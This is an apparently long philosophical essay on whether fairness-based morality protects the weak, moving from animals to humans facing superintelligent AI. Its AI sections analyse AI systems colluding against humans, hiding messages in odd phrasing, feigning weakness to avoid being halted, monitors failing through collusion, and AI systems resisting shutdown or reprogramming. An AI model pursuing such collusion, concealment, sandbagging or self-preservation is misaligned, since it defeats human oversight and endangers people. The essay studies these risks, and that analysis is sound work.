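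Rowlands treats the original position as a way of reasoning in which a person sets aside one fact about himself at a time. A man asks what rules he would want if he were not male, and then what he would want if he were not rich. He has to know what women want and how a rule would affect them, but he does not have to imagine what it is like to be a woman. In the same way, someone choosing rules for hens needs to know whether crowding makes them suffer, but not what it is like to be a hen.

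The chooser still has to compare the hen's suffering in crowded conditions with the human's loss in going without meat. If he used Binmore's social indices, and his society gave hens an index near zero, he could sincerely imagine himself as a hen and still leave her almost nothing. Rowlands would not let him use such a local custom, but he would still have to make that comparison himself.

The objection about identity therefore defeats the moral claim only if one also gives up role reversal between humans. It does count against the prediction, to the extent that the prediction relies on people insuring themselves, because people who are certain they will never be pigs won't protect pigs out of self-interest.

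### Where the widening would stop

Nobody earns the ability to feel, any more than they earn their species, so it seems that the veil should also hide whether the parties can feel, and that they should provide for the chance of being a rock. Rowlands replies with an imaginary conversation in which God warns him that he may come back as a rock. Rowlands asks whether he would feel anything, learns that he would not, and makes no provision for rocks, because nothing could matter to him if he were one. The rules therefore cover every being that the chooser could rationally worry about becoming. This also answers Carruthers's point about mountains and ancient buildings, since nothing matters to them either.

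The reply does not settle which animals can feel, and it may require more than Rowlands's readers would accept. Suppose the chooser is on a farm with one farmer and 99 hens, and has an equal chance of being the farmer or any of the hens. He is 99% likely to be a hen, so he will choose rules that suit hens almost entirely. Rawls's parties would ignore how many hens there are, because they look only at the worst outcome, but they too would probably attend to the hens first.

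Carruthers thinks that even equal standing for animals, allowing for their different needs, is more extreme than people should be prepared to accept. This objection counts against the moral claim only as far as one trusts common opinion about animals, which the argument challenges. It does make the prediction less likely, because people seldom adopt rules that require them to give up so much.

### Why anyone would accept so wide a veil

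Carruthers's main objection is that a veil of ignorance that hid people's species would make it unclear where moral ideas come from and why anyone should care about them. He thinks humans have an innate idea of rules that others could freely accept, and an innate desire to justify themselves by such rules, because both helped the species survive. If this is what human morality is, he argues, humans have no moral standpoint from which to say that it must be extended to animals.

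Rowlands replies that the critic is confusing the origin of morality with its content. Moral feelings may exist because they helped genes to spread, but nobody concludes that morality protects only genes. He credits Singer with the point that morality can develop in ways that do not fit its origin, and even conflict with it. Rowlands also does not need a standpoint outside human morality, because he starts from the belief, which many people already hold, that unearned traits should not decide how anyone fares.

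This answers the objection about origins better than the one about motive. Rowlands offers a reason to people who hold that belief and want to be consistent. But if a farmer thinks the belief applies only among humans, Rowlands can offer no advantage in return for treating hens better. That would defeat the moral claim if Gauthier is right that people have reason to accept moral limits only when they benefit from them. Rowlands rejects this view and takes the farmer's reluctance to show only that the farmer will probably not change.

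Binmore's account supports that prediction. He says that people will not agree to a reform on grounds of fairness if their own customs make it seem unfair. One of his examples is the emancipation of women at a time when even the philosopher Spinoza wrote of their natural inferiority. But he allows that people who want a different society can change its rules if enough of them are close to power. Unlike women, animals cannot press for such a change themselves, so they can gain from it only if some humans want it on their behalf.

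## The case that protection of the weak has other sources

People give money to animal shelters even though they will never need that protection themselves. The conclusion of the exclusion argument is only that fairness gives humans no reason to protect animals. If fairness is just one part of morality, humans may have other reasons to treat animals well even if that conclusion is true.

### Hume's laws of humanity

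Hume imagines creatures much weaker than humans and argues that humans owe them gentle treatment but not justice, so "compassion and kindness" are the only check on human power over them.

The duty to protect the weak rests on sympathy. As Zagorac explains, Hume's *Treatise* uses the word for the way one being's feelings pass to another. Someone who sees a hen with a broken leg feels some of her distress. This stirs what Hume later called humanity, people's preference for the happiness of others over their misery, even when they gain nothing by it. The onlooker then disapproves of whoever hurt the hen and may help her. She need not give him anything in return or even know that he exists, since people feel the same way about characters in plays. The duty therefore doesn't depend on whether he could ever be in her position or whether she has any power. Hume thought it unreasonable to deny that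 humans can be kind without expecting to gain, because even animals are sometimes kind to other species.

The hen has no claim that she, or anyone on her behalf, can press. If a farmer seizes his neighbour's field, the neighbour can demand it back and a court can make the farmer return it. If the farmer starves his hen, onlookers may call him cruel, but on Hume's account he has taken nothing that belonged to her. Zagorac says such creatures can be victims of inhumanity but not of injustice. The difference matters most when interests conflict, because Hume says the weak creatures must give up whatever humans covet. The laws of humanity therefore affect how gently humans treat them but do not stop humans from taking what they have. A farmer who obeyed these laws would not torment his hens, but he would still take their eggs. It is less clear whether he could kill them for meat.

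### Justice that depends on what someone is

Other philosophers think the weak have claims of justice too. In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan contrasted two views of whom people owe justice to. Under justice as reciprocity, which includes Gauthier's theory, people owe justice only to those who can contribute to cooperation. Under subject-centred justice, they owe it to someone because of her own characteristics, such as having needs, whether or not she is useful to them.

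*The Limits of Reciprocity* (Schmidtz 2012) quotes one of Buchanan's objections to justice as reciprocity, the view that people owe justice only to contributors. The way a society organises cooperation helps to determine who counts as a contributor, and the view gives no way to judge whether that arrangement is just. A man who cannot read may contribute in a farming village but be unemployable in a city where most work is done in offices. If people owe justice only to contributors, he loses his claim to it when the village becomes a city, and he cannot complain that the change was unjust to him. The objection is strongest for people with disabilities, whose ability to contribute depends heavily on what others build. Schmidtz puts reciprocity at the core of a just society, but he thinks that any single principle is only one element of justice.

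Nussbaum (2006) developed a theory of the second kind in *Frontiers of Justice*. She objects that social contract theories neglect people with disabilities, people in other countries and animals. As Basas explains in a review of the book, these theories start from two able-bodied people in equal positions who each expect to gain from dealing with the other. Nussbaum starts instead from what a creature needs to live with dignity. A just society gives each person the means to exercise basic capabilities, such as being healthy, playing and living with others. A person with a severe mental impairment has a claim to these means regardless of what she can offer in return.

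Nussbaum extends the theory to animals that can feel, and the capabilities that matter for an animal are those typical of its species. A hen does not need to vote, but she does need room to move, so a farmer who keeps her in a cage too small to turn round in would be treating her unjustly as well as unkindly. In *Frontiers of Justice*, the claims belong to individual animals, so it does not matter whether there are more hens, and humans who wipe out a species act unjustly because of what they do to its members. Preserving the species may be good for other reasons.

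Some defenders of Rawls reply that his theory can protect people with disabilities without abandoning reciprocity. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, reviews two of their proposals. Samuel Freeman would use Ronald Dworkin's imaginary insurance scheme, in which people decide what cover to buy against disability if they all run the same risk. No adult runs a risk of having been born disabled, so for those disabled from birth the scheme relies on a pretended risk, as the veil of ignorance does. Jonathan Quong would appeal to a separate duty to help people in distress, whether or not they can contribute. Lister objects that, as long as the basic principles cover only contributors, such additions look ad hoc. Their proponents rely on a conviction that disabled people have claims, which the theory itself gives them no reason to hold.

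Lister's own solution is to ask why some duties depend on reciprocity. He thinks that people share fairly in order to establish a relationship in which each recognises the other as an equal. One person cannot do this alone, so nobody has to share fairly with someone who could do the same and refuses. But a severely disabled woman who cannot contribute has not refused, so this limit does not apply to her. Other duties do not depend on reciprocity. People must not torture even a torturer, and they must save someone from drowning if they can do so with little risk or effort, even if he would not do the same for them. Lister's explanation is that these cases involve something important apart from the relationship, such as a life or intense fear and suffering. Hens can suffer too, so the duty not to cause intense suffering would seem to cover them, even if the duty to share fairly does not.

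### Whether concern for others could have evolved

These theories give the weak a claim to protection, but they do not explain why the strong would honour it. Few would if evolution had made people care only about themselves and their relatives. Binmore assumes that people are like this, apart from small and unreliable exceptions, and Seabright criticised him for that assumption.

Binmore needs a sense of justice to explain how closely watched foragers chose among the possible pacts. Seabright thinks such people could have chosen by plain bargaining, in which the stronger get more and anyone who held back for the sake of justice would have lost out. He also thinks foragers often went unseen. A man who found honey in the forest, for example, could eat some of it and hide the rest. Foragers who often went unseen could not have relied on self-interest to keep a pact, because people would have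 cheated whenever they were alone.

Seabright concludes that people evolved to care about others for reasons besides self-interest and kinship. He concentrates on strong reciprocity, which means answering kindness with kindness and cheating with revenge even when doing so brings no benefit. Selection can favour strong reciprocators because others are readier to help someone who will return the help regardless than someone who will return it only when it suits him, provided that they can tell the two apart. Seabright borrows the suggestion that laughter evolved as a sign that someone is a strong reciprocator, because almost nobody can fake it well. A few strong reciprocators can also change how everyone behaves, because selfish people will imitate them to gain a reputation for being trustworthy.

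He thinks a sense of justice could have grown out of this habit, with role reversal starting from gratitude. Someone who wants to repay help he got when he was hungry does best to wait until his helper is hungry, and he has to put himself in the helper's place to know when that is.

Gratitude protects some people whom self-interest would not. Binmore says that grown children look after their elderly parents because the community would censure them otherwise. On Seabright's account, they may do it even when nobody is watching, because their parents once looked after them. But gratitude would not protect someone who has been unable to help anyone since birth, and it would protect a hen only if her owner saw her eggs as a favour. Seabright leaves open whether people also evolved other kinds of concern. Protecting the helpless requires something closer to Hume's sympathy. Seabright's argument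 does not show that such sympathy evolved, although it weakens the assumption that selection would have removed it.

Replying in *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore agrees that bargaining would choose between pacts as well as fairness does, and says it often replaces fairness in modern business. But he thinks fairness evolved before people had enough language to negotiate. He also thinks that watching others takes little effort in a small community, and recalls that his neighbours in a village enjoyed keeping track of his movements. Against the idea that people show reliable signs of good character, he points to newspaper reports of successful deceit.

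Binmore accepts that people care about others. He finds it unsurprising that most people will make small sacrifices even for total strangers, since everyone in an ancestral band would have been some kind of relative, but he denies that many will regularly make large ones. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret laboratory games. More than half of players cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and many economists take such results as evidence that people care about their partners. Binmore thinks that players bring in habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again. In similar games, where players can pay into a fund that benefits everyone, surveys found that about 90% of players ended up paying nothing after some practice.

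Seabright answers that practice has less effect in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Binmore accepts this but explains it differently. Any division can be a Nash equilibrium of that game, so players who arrive with a habit of fair division have little reason to unlearn it. It is hard to separate the two explanations with such games, and they show little about the helpless, since a player who can refuse an offer has some power. The dictator game comes closer, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. Binmore says its results fit his view that people make small sacrifices.

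Even on his view, a few people who care can have a large effect. He describes a labour-market model in which one person in eight returns good treatment until somebody breaks the pattern, and everyone else is selfish. Employers choose between high and low wages, and well-paid workers choose whether to work hard. In one equilibrium, selfish workers work hard until the last round, because employers who see one worker shirk may start paying low wages, and others may then follow.

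Something similar could protect a hen. Suppose a farmer earns 10 from each customer if he gives his hens room and 11 if he crowds them. If more than one customer in eleven would leave him for crowding them, he does better to give them room, even if neither he nor most of his customers care about hens. But the customers who would leave must know how he keeps his hens and care enough about them to change farmers, which for most people would be a small sacrifice of the kind Binmore allows.

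### Whether kindness is less reliable than insurance

The main objection to relying on kindness is that it depends on the mood of the powerful. Zagorac accepts that what Hume calls humanity is better than nothing, but thinks it gives the vulnerable too little protection. People can in principle feel for any creature, but they mostly help those close to them, and not always even then. Hume treats some acts of kindness as duties, such as a parent's care for a child and the giving of the rich to the needy, but he considers most of them admirable rather than required. The strong also decide what is good for the weak. In an example Zagorac takes from Michael Ridge, travellers with advanced technology meet rational beings whose planet faces ecological ruin. The beings understand the danger and want to stay, but the travellers, convinced that they are doing good, move them by force. Even when the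 strong treat the weak gently, the weak still depend on them.

But insurance is no more reliable once power shifts. Suppose that Adam, one of Binmore's two foragers, acquires a flock that gives him four portions of food a day, while Eve still finds no food on half of her days. With the values used earlier, he now gets 12 a day by keeping everything. If they kept pooling their food and splitting it equally, he would get 12 on her lucky days and 9 on the others, an average of 10.5. Eve used to be able to punish him by refusing to share, but now he is better off if she refuses, so the pact ends even though she has done nothing wrong.

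Adam might still feed her out of kindness. On one of her hungry days, giving her a first portion would lower his welfare by 1 and raise hers by 6, so he will give it if he counts her welfare at more than one-sixth of his own. A second portion would lower his welfare by 2 and raise hers by 3, so he will give it only if he counts hers at more than two-thirds. If his concern for her falls between these thresholds, she gets one portion, which is less than she got under the pact but more than self-interest would now give her. If he counts her welfare at less than one-eighth of his own, the weight Hamilton's rule implies for a full cousin, he gives her nothing.

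The balance of power has changed in this way in the past. Seabright suggests that societies between the foragers and modern industry may have accepted such unequal rules because many of them depended on slaves, who could not walk away from the social contract as a disgruntled forager could. Lister reports Brian Barry's more general argument that when one side is much stronger, it can dominate the other instead of cooperating, so a theory that requires only mutual benefit will permit deeply unjust rules.

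Kindness can fail to protect the weak when self-interest does, as in Hume's example of the Europeans and the Indians, but it does not have to. Adam's self-interest stops protecting Eve as soon as he no longer needs her, while his concern for her may continue.

People can also make kind treatment more dependable by requiring it by law. Quong argues that if people have a duty to help those in distress, and helping takes the efforts of many, the state may compel everyone to do their part. A law against cruelty to hens similarly restrains a farmer on the days when he feels no pity. Enough people must still care about hens to pass the law and keep it in force, but they need not rely on every farmer being kind.

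## The case that fairness among AI systems would leave humans out

Brian Barry's species with much better technology could be AI systems rather than beings from another planet. Companies are competing to build more capable AI, and some researchers expect this to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every task. Humans might then be as weak relative to AI systems as Hume's creatures are relative to humans.

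The argument concerns norms among AI systems, meaning the rules that AI systems come to follow and enforce in dealing with one another, as distinct from rules that their developers train into them. AI systems that trade computing power or divide up work would have much the same use for such norms as foragers have. Like Hume's creatures, humans might get no protection from these norms, because AI systems could never change places with humans, would have nothing to gain or fear from humans, and could make agreements that humans could not check. Each of these three claims requires different assumptions about what AI can do, but none requires AI systems to have feelings. Here, saying that a system wants something means only that it reliably acts to bring it about.

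### No AI system will be a hungry human

Two AI systems that each run short of computing power on some days, and cannot predict which ones, have the same reason to pool it as Adam and Eve had to pool food. But neither system will ever go hungry. In the earlier vote on food transfers, each system's chance of being the one without food is 0, so a self-interested system would vote to give a hungry human nothing.

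The claim that an AI system could never occupy a human's position applies as much to a simple chatbot as to a superintelligence, but it depends on how one describes that position. An AI system cannot become human, but it could become the weaker party if a newer system overtook it. The argument therefore has to assume either that AI systems would not see this as the same position as a human's or that they would not fear being overtaken.

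An AI system that had no real chance of changing places with a human could still imagine doing so, but *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome* (Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris, 2016) questions whether it would have reason to. People tend to assume that humans and persons of another biological species would have the same reasons to respect each other as humans have among themselves. The paper casts doubt on extending this assumption to artificial persons, whose nature might be so different that they and humans could not live peacefully in the same territory. The title refers to Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, who argues that Jews are like Christians because both bleed when pricked, die when poisoned and take revenge when wronged. An AI system does not bleed, so much of his speech would give it no reason to see itself in a human.

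*What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, raises a related doubt. It argues that superintelligences could reliably benefit humans only if they understood "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that others can thwart, or experiences that can be distressing. That condition may be too strong, because a superintelligence could learn what hunger does to people, and by Rowlands's argument about hens it would not need to know what hunger feels like. Its different nature would not stop it from reversing roles with humans, but might leave it without a motive to do so.

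### What humans could withhold or destroy

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the power humans would have over AI as a bargain over a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share, and the AI systems, which he mostly treats as one party, get the rest. He asks when an AI that doesn't care about humans would still leave them at least as well off as they were before AI.

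The share of the stock that humans need depends on how productive AI makes the resources they hold. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, humans need a fifth of the stock if AI makes their resources five times as productive. The most that an uncaring AI will give up is the output it would lose without human help plus the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, each measured as a fraction of what it could produce with the whole stock and human help. The table uses made-up values to show how this sum might change as AI becomes more capable.

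| | Output lost without humans | Damage humans could do | Most the AI would give up | Enough for humans, who need 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs much human work | 50% | 10% | 60% | Yes |
| AI needs some human work | 15% | 10% | 25% | Yes |
| AI needs little human work | 5% | 10% | 15% | No |
| AI needs no human work | 0% | 1% | 1% | No |

In the second row, an AI that gave humans the fifth they need would do so partly to avoid trouble, and would do better if there were no humans at all. The table also shows only the most that humans could get. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them just enough to keep them working, or what they would have if talks failed, whichever was more. Humans could end up worse off than before AI, even if the AI depended on them completely. Rival AI systems could bid up the price of human help, but not beyond what the help was worth to them.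 Groups of people who could supply the same thing would undercut one another, so the bargaining power would belong to whoever controlled something that AI could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

While AI still needs human work, people have some power even over an AI they cannot punish. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), such an AI could seize what people have made but not what they have yet to make. If people threaten to produce only enough to live on, a patient AI does better to pay them in advance than to rob them. The threat no longer works once the AI can make the same goods itself. Mohseni points to horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

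Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will come to depend less on humans and that the damage they could do will shrink relative to its output. The dependence would end if AI could do all the work that humans do and robots could make and maintain the computers it runs on. It might never end if new tasks for people kept appearing. People who can destroy 10 units of output are a serious threat to an AI that produces 100 and a minor one to an AI that produces 10,000. But people who can cut the power to a data centre can destroy all of its output, however large that is. For the threat to fade, they would have to lose that kind of control, or the AI would have to spread beyond their reach.

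### Agreements that humans could not check

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He thought the natural equilibrium was for the twenty to cooperate with one another but not with humans, who could not join their agreements, partly because humans cannot reason reliably about the systems' code.

Others who write about AI risk have described how such a pact might work:

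1. Each system states its own goals precisely enough for the others to check.
2. Together the systems design a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of theirs.
3. Each system inspects the successor and, if satisfied, hands over its resources.

Humans could not join because they do not know how to state their values in this form, and they could not tell whether the successor would act on those values. One of the systems could help them, but that would only give it another claimant to share with. The weights in the mixture have the same function as Binmore's social indices, and humans would have a weight of zero.

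Gauthier's reasoning leads to a similar result, because his constrained maximizers gain only when others can recognise them. If humans could not tell a trustworthy AI from one that was pretending, they would treat both alike, and an AI would gain nothing by being trustworthy towards them, even if it could read humans very well.

The pact depends on being able to work out an AI system's goal from its learned parameters. Neither people nor AI systems can do this reliably for today's leading systems, which have vast numbers of parameters. Superintelligences might learn to do it, but if people did too, they could build a system they trusted to bargain for them.

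Merely hiding their dealings would be much easier for AI systems. Systems that exchange text could, for instance, conceal messages in slightly odd phrasing. People might then lose track of what AI systems agree among themselves while those systems still needed human work, and might also fail to notice that they were losing power. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding were easy enough, highly capable systems would gain by appearing weak, whether or not they meant people well.

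People could use some AI systems to watch others, as the farmer's neighbours could watch how he treats his hens. Mohseni's model shows how this can fail. Suppose AI systems have a rule of leaving a fifth of their resources to humans, and those that keep more grow faster. Monitors catch half of the systems that break the rule and take half of their resources, so a rule-breaker gains 20% but loses 25% on average. But if the monitors are drawn from the same systems, and rule-breakers do not report one another, a breaker's expected loss falls as breakers become more common. Once breakers make up more than a fifth of all systems, the expected loss is smaller than the 20% gain and the rule collapses.

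### Why rivals might side with one another

AI systems with different goals might seem more likely to fight each other than to combine against humans. A system whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips cannot achieve it while sharing the world with one that makes pencils, and either might reward humans for helping it against the other.

AI systems with opposed goals can still make a deal. Suppose two equally strong systems each want as much as possible of 100 units of resources. If they fight, they destroy 10 units and each has an even chance of winning the other 90, so each gets 45 on average. If they split the resources evenly and give humans nothing, each gets 50.

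One system could instead fight with humans on its side and give them 20 units if it won. It would keep 70 units after a win, so it would prefer fighting to an even split only if human help raised its chance of winning above about 71%. If humans asked for only 5 units, their help would have to raise the chance above about 59%. Humans could therefore play rivals off against each other if their help raised one side's chance of winning enough and they did not ask for much. If their help made no difference, the chance would stay at 50%, and neither system would fight even if the help were free.

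The even split holds only if each system can trust the other to keep it. A system that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to accept the same terms later, when it could take more. Two systems could solve this problem by building the successor described above or, like foragers, by remaining able to punish each other. The prediction that they would side with one another is therefore weaker if one is gaining power faster than the other.

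Superintelligences would need some way of choosing among possible deals, even if they could predict each other's choices without talking. Some people think they could, because good reasoners reason alike. But two systems may both know that an agreement beats a war, while each prefers a split of 60 to 40 in its own favour. On Binmore's account, foragers use fairness to choose among such deals.

AI systems might also be bad at cooperating with one another. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that most AI research treats the world as a fixed source of feedback, although other parties will change their behaviour in response to what an AI does. They define cooperation as the process through which parties who affect one another settle on an equilibrium, and they doubt that a superintelligence built this way would be cooperative.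 If they are right, AI systems are less likely to form a pact, but this would not protect humans, because the same systems would probably be no better at cooperating with humans.

### The comparison with conquerors

Defenders of the prediction often compare humans to peoples who faced colonial powers. In one version, a member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to set two rival industrial nations against each other. He meets their envoys only occasionally, while the envoys talk to each other constantly and understand each other's hints. The two nations learn his plan and strike a bargain at his tribe's expense. The story requires only that the strong communicate with one another more often and more easily than with the weak, not that anyone inspect code.

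European powers divided much of Africa by agreement, but rival conquerors have often competed for local allies. The Tlaxcalans helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs and kept special privileges under Spanish rule. Ethiopia bought rifles from competing European countries and used them to defeat Italy in 1896. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British and French colonies, although it had to give up territory. Anyone who looks only at peoples the powers divided among themselves will overestimate how reliably the strong cooperate. European governments also had centuries of practice making treaties with one another, and AI systems with very different designs might lack such experience.

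In other ways the comparison with colonialism is too optimistic about humans. Colonial powers usually needed local labour, and Ethiopians could use a European rifle as well as Europeans could. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead compares AI to an invasive species, because developers design AI to do what humans now do, and an invasive species can displace a native one by living the same way more successfully. Unlike native species, though, humans design AI and can still decide whether to let it in.

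### Exclusion without harm

Even if norms among AI systems gave humans no protection, AI systems would not necessarily harm them. Humans have no pact with deep-sea animals, but they leave many of them alone because those animals have nothing humans want. Mohseni accepts that humans would be no worse off if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI could hurt humans without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

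An AI that cared about humans might also leave them enough resources. Mohseni gives the AI's concern a weight between 0, if it pursues only its own goal, and 1, if it pursues only human welfare. If the AI no longer needs humans, they cannot threaten it, and they still need a fifth of all resources, the weight required to leave them better off than before AI depends on how much the AI could make of what it wants using all resources. The weight must be more than 0.24 if it could make 1 unit, 0.76 if it could make 10, and 0.97 if it could make 100, because the more it could make, the more it gives up by leaving humans their fifth.

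These figures depend on the units used to compare the AI's goal with human welfare. The weight approaches 1 only if the AI always has a use for more resources and its gains from them grow faster than humans' gains do. If its goal can be satisfied, or if technology reduces what humans need quickly enough, less concern for humans would be enough. That concern would also have to last, and the essay from Oxford University Press suggests that superintelligences designed to be friendly might one day conclude that humans do not matter and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose.

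## The case that fairness among AI systems could still cover humans

An AI system that could safely ignore humans might still have a reason to protect them. It might fear that a stronger agent would judge it by how it had treated them, it might gain by trading with them, or it might have learned from people to care about humans.

### Treating inferiors as one hopes superiors will treat oneself

An AI system may one day become the weaker party, for instance if a newer system overtakes it. The British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that could design better machines than themselves, apparently proposed a rule for that situation. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, paraphrases Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, could not find where Good had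 published the rule and remembered only hearing of it in the 1960s.

Vinge thought Good's rule was a wonderful idea, but he reports that most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. Between equals, the person who receives a kindness can return it. Under Good's rule, the kindness goes to the weak, who cannot return it, and the strong, who could return a kindness, have not received one.

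It is still possible to say when the rule would pay. Suppose that an AI system can spare weaker parties at a cost c. There is a chance s that it will later meet a stronger agent, and good treatment by that agent would be worth b to it. Let d be the amount by which its kindness to the weak raises the probability that the stronger agent treats it well. Then the rule pays if

s × d × b > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system holds 100 units of resources. A kind superior would let it keep 80 and an unkind one would take everything, so b is 80. The system has a 30% chance of meeting a superior, and its own kindness would raise its chance of good treatment by 25 percentage points, so d is 0.25. The left side is then 0.3 × 0.25 × 80 = 6. The system gains by leaving humans 5 units but loses by leaving them 20, the fifth of all resources that humans needed in Mohseni's example. Giving up 20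 units would be worthwhile only if d were more than 0.83.

The value of d is the hardest to defend, because a superior that has already won gains nothing by rewarding past kindness. It might still reward kindness if it feared a superior of its own, or if other agents punished those who broke the rule. The weaker system might also expect the stronger agent to reason the same way, and so treat its own choice as evidence of what the stronger agent will choose. In that case, its kindness would not cause the good treatment, and decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act.

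### Why the strongest agent must not know that it is the strongest

Suppose ten selfish AI systems have a fixed order of strength that they all know. The strongest has nobody to fear, so s is 0 and it spares no one. The second strongest has only the strongest to fear, and the strongest will treat it badly whatever it does, so d is 0 and it spares no one either. The third can work this out, so it also spares no one, and the same reasoning continues down to the weakest. Selfish agents therefore follow Good's rule only if none of them can be sure that it is the strongest. Like Adam and Eve, they need real uncertainty about their position, in this case about who outranks whom.

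Humans could lose out even if every AI system feared a stronger one, because the systems might adopt a rule that protected only weaker AI systems. Suppose a system gives up 2 units by sparing weaker AI systems and 5 more by sparing humans. With the earlier numbers, giving up the extra 5 is worthwhile only if sparing humans raises the chance that a stronger system will treat the system well by a further 21 percentage points. If stronger systems look only at how a system treated other AI systems, sparing humans doesn't raise that chance at all, and humans get no protection.

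A system might still adopt the wider rule because it cannot tell where a superior will draw the line. A superior with a very different design might see little difference between an older AI system and a human. But a system will give up 5 units to guard against this only if it thinks it fairly likely, and for AI systems that share a design and a way of communicating, the obvious place to draw the line is between themselves and humans.

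Vinge thought that if people managed to follow Good's rule, this would be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is elsewhere. People who keep hens in cages do not follow it, perhaps because most people do not expect a stronger species to arrive and hold them to account for how they treat hens.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Even the most powerful system on Earth might face something more powerful than itself. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. His candidates include advanced civilisations elsewhere in a vast or infinite universe, whoever is running the world if it is a computer simulation, a god, and superintelligences that humans have yet to build.

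Bostrom also describes how such a host could affect places it does not control, which bears on d. It might predict how an agent there behaves and adjust what it does elsewhere in ways that matter to the agent. The agent might also come within the host's reach later, as when a civilisation meets a more advanced one. Bostrom thinks the members of a host may share norms, much as people and countries do, and that any new superintelligence would have both selfish and moral reasons to respect those norms.

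Those norms need not protect humans. Bostrom thinks an exclusive concern with human welfare may be "objectionable and unwise", and compares it to a person's selfishness. He imagines that a host might settle its norms by giving powerful civilisations more votes, which would leave humans with few. But he also observes that human wishes are fairly easy to satisfy. People would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so a host might welcome an AI with human values more than one that always wanted more.

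He also warns that some of the selfish reasons for respecting cosmic norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have. He compares the situation to a veil of ignorance, though it is closer to the foragers' veil of uncertainty, because the uncertainty is real rather than imagined. A superintelligence that became certain it had no superior would set s to 0.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay from 2026, lists five assumptions the argument rests on. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some sense humans would recognise, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Even if each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would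 be only about a third.

The essay also gives reasons to doubt particular steps. Some civilisations might hide from one another or take no interest in what happens elsewhere. Messages between stars take years, so neighbours might in effect meet only once, whereas foragers meet every day. Civilisations that never make contact could coordinate only by predicting one another, which works badly if their minds are very different. The essay calls a rule domination rather than a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort.

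Without evidence about what a host would want, a larger b does not strengthen the case for leaving humans anything. If b were a million units, s × d would only have to exceed five in a million to justify leaving humans 5 units. But a host might instead favour superintelligences that wasted nothing on humans, in which case d would be negative and a large b would count just as heavily against humans.

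### Peace through trade

Humans may be able to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace without help from a stronger agent. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans could do this by granting AI systems some of the legal rights that corporations have.

They start from current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A system that expects this has reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its goals once the company has shut it down or reprogrammed it. People then have reason to act before the system does. They model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side tries to disable the other, although both would be better off at peace.

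Threats of punishment would add little, because the system already expects its owner to turn it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help on its own, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI became more capable, and it would benefit AI systems only by making people worse off. The abstract of an earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* predicts that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one humans grant some animals, would also have little effect.

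They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might then give an AI system computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. A single contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, and a long series of them could make future trade worth more to each side than defeating the other.

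Suppose an AI system would have 60 units if it attacked and won, but only 40 if it kept the peace without trading, so it attacks. Now suppose trade brings it 3 units a year, and each year there is a 90% chance that trade will continue for another. Trade is then worth 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 units on average. That makes peace worth 70, so the system does better to keep it. If trade brought only 1 unit a year, peace would be worth 50 and the system would attack.

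Trade would also give AI systems something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter them. Salib and Goldstein do not think these rights would solve every problem, and they discuss the danger that AI systems would use the rights to gain power.

If AI systems dealt with one another under the same courts and property law as humans, they might become reluctant to rob humans. A system that had cheated a person might seem a risky partner to other systems, and a norm among AI systems would then protect humans even though it had not developed for their sake. But settlers who took land from indigenous peoples still traded it among themselves under strict rules of ownership. The folk theorem permits both patterns. Which one AI systems settled on would depend on whether they saw a system's robbing of humans as a sign of how it would treat them.

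### When humans have little left to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein think that condition could hold for longer than many people expect. Humans may remain better than AI at some valuable activities for a while, and even after that they may have a comparative advantage, meaning they give up less than AI does by doing a particular job.

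Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce either 100 units of research or 10 repairs, while a person can produce either 1 unit of research or 2 repairs. The system is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of research for every repair it does. If it gives a person 10 units of research in exchange for two repairs, it gives up 10 units instead of the 20 it would lose by doing the repairs itself. The person gets ten times as much research as they could have produced in that hour.

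Both sides gain from this trade, but the person may still not earn enough to live on, and the AI system may still prefer theft. An hour of the person's work is worth at most 20 units to the system. If the land and energy that support the person could instead run computers that produced 30 units for every hour the person works, the system would do better to take the land and energy. Property law would forbid this, but the gains from trade were supposed to be the system's reason to obey the law.

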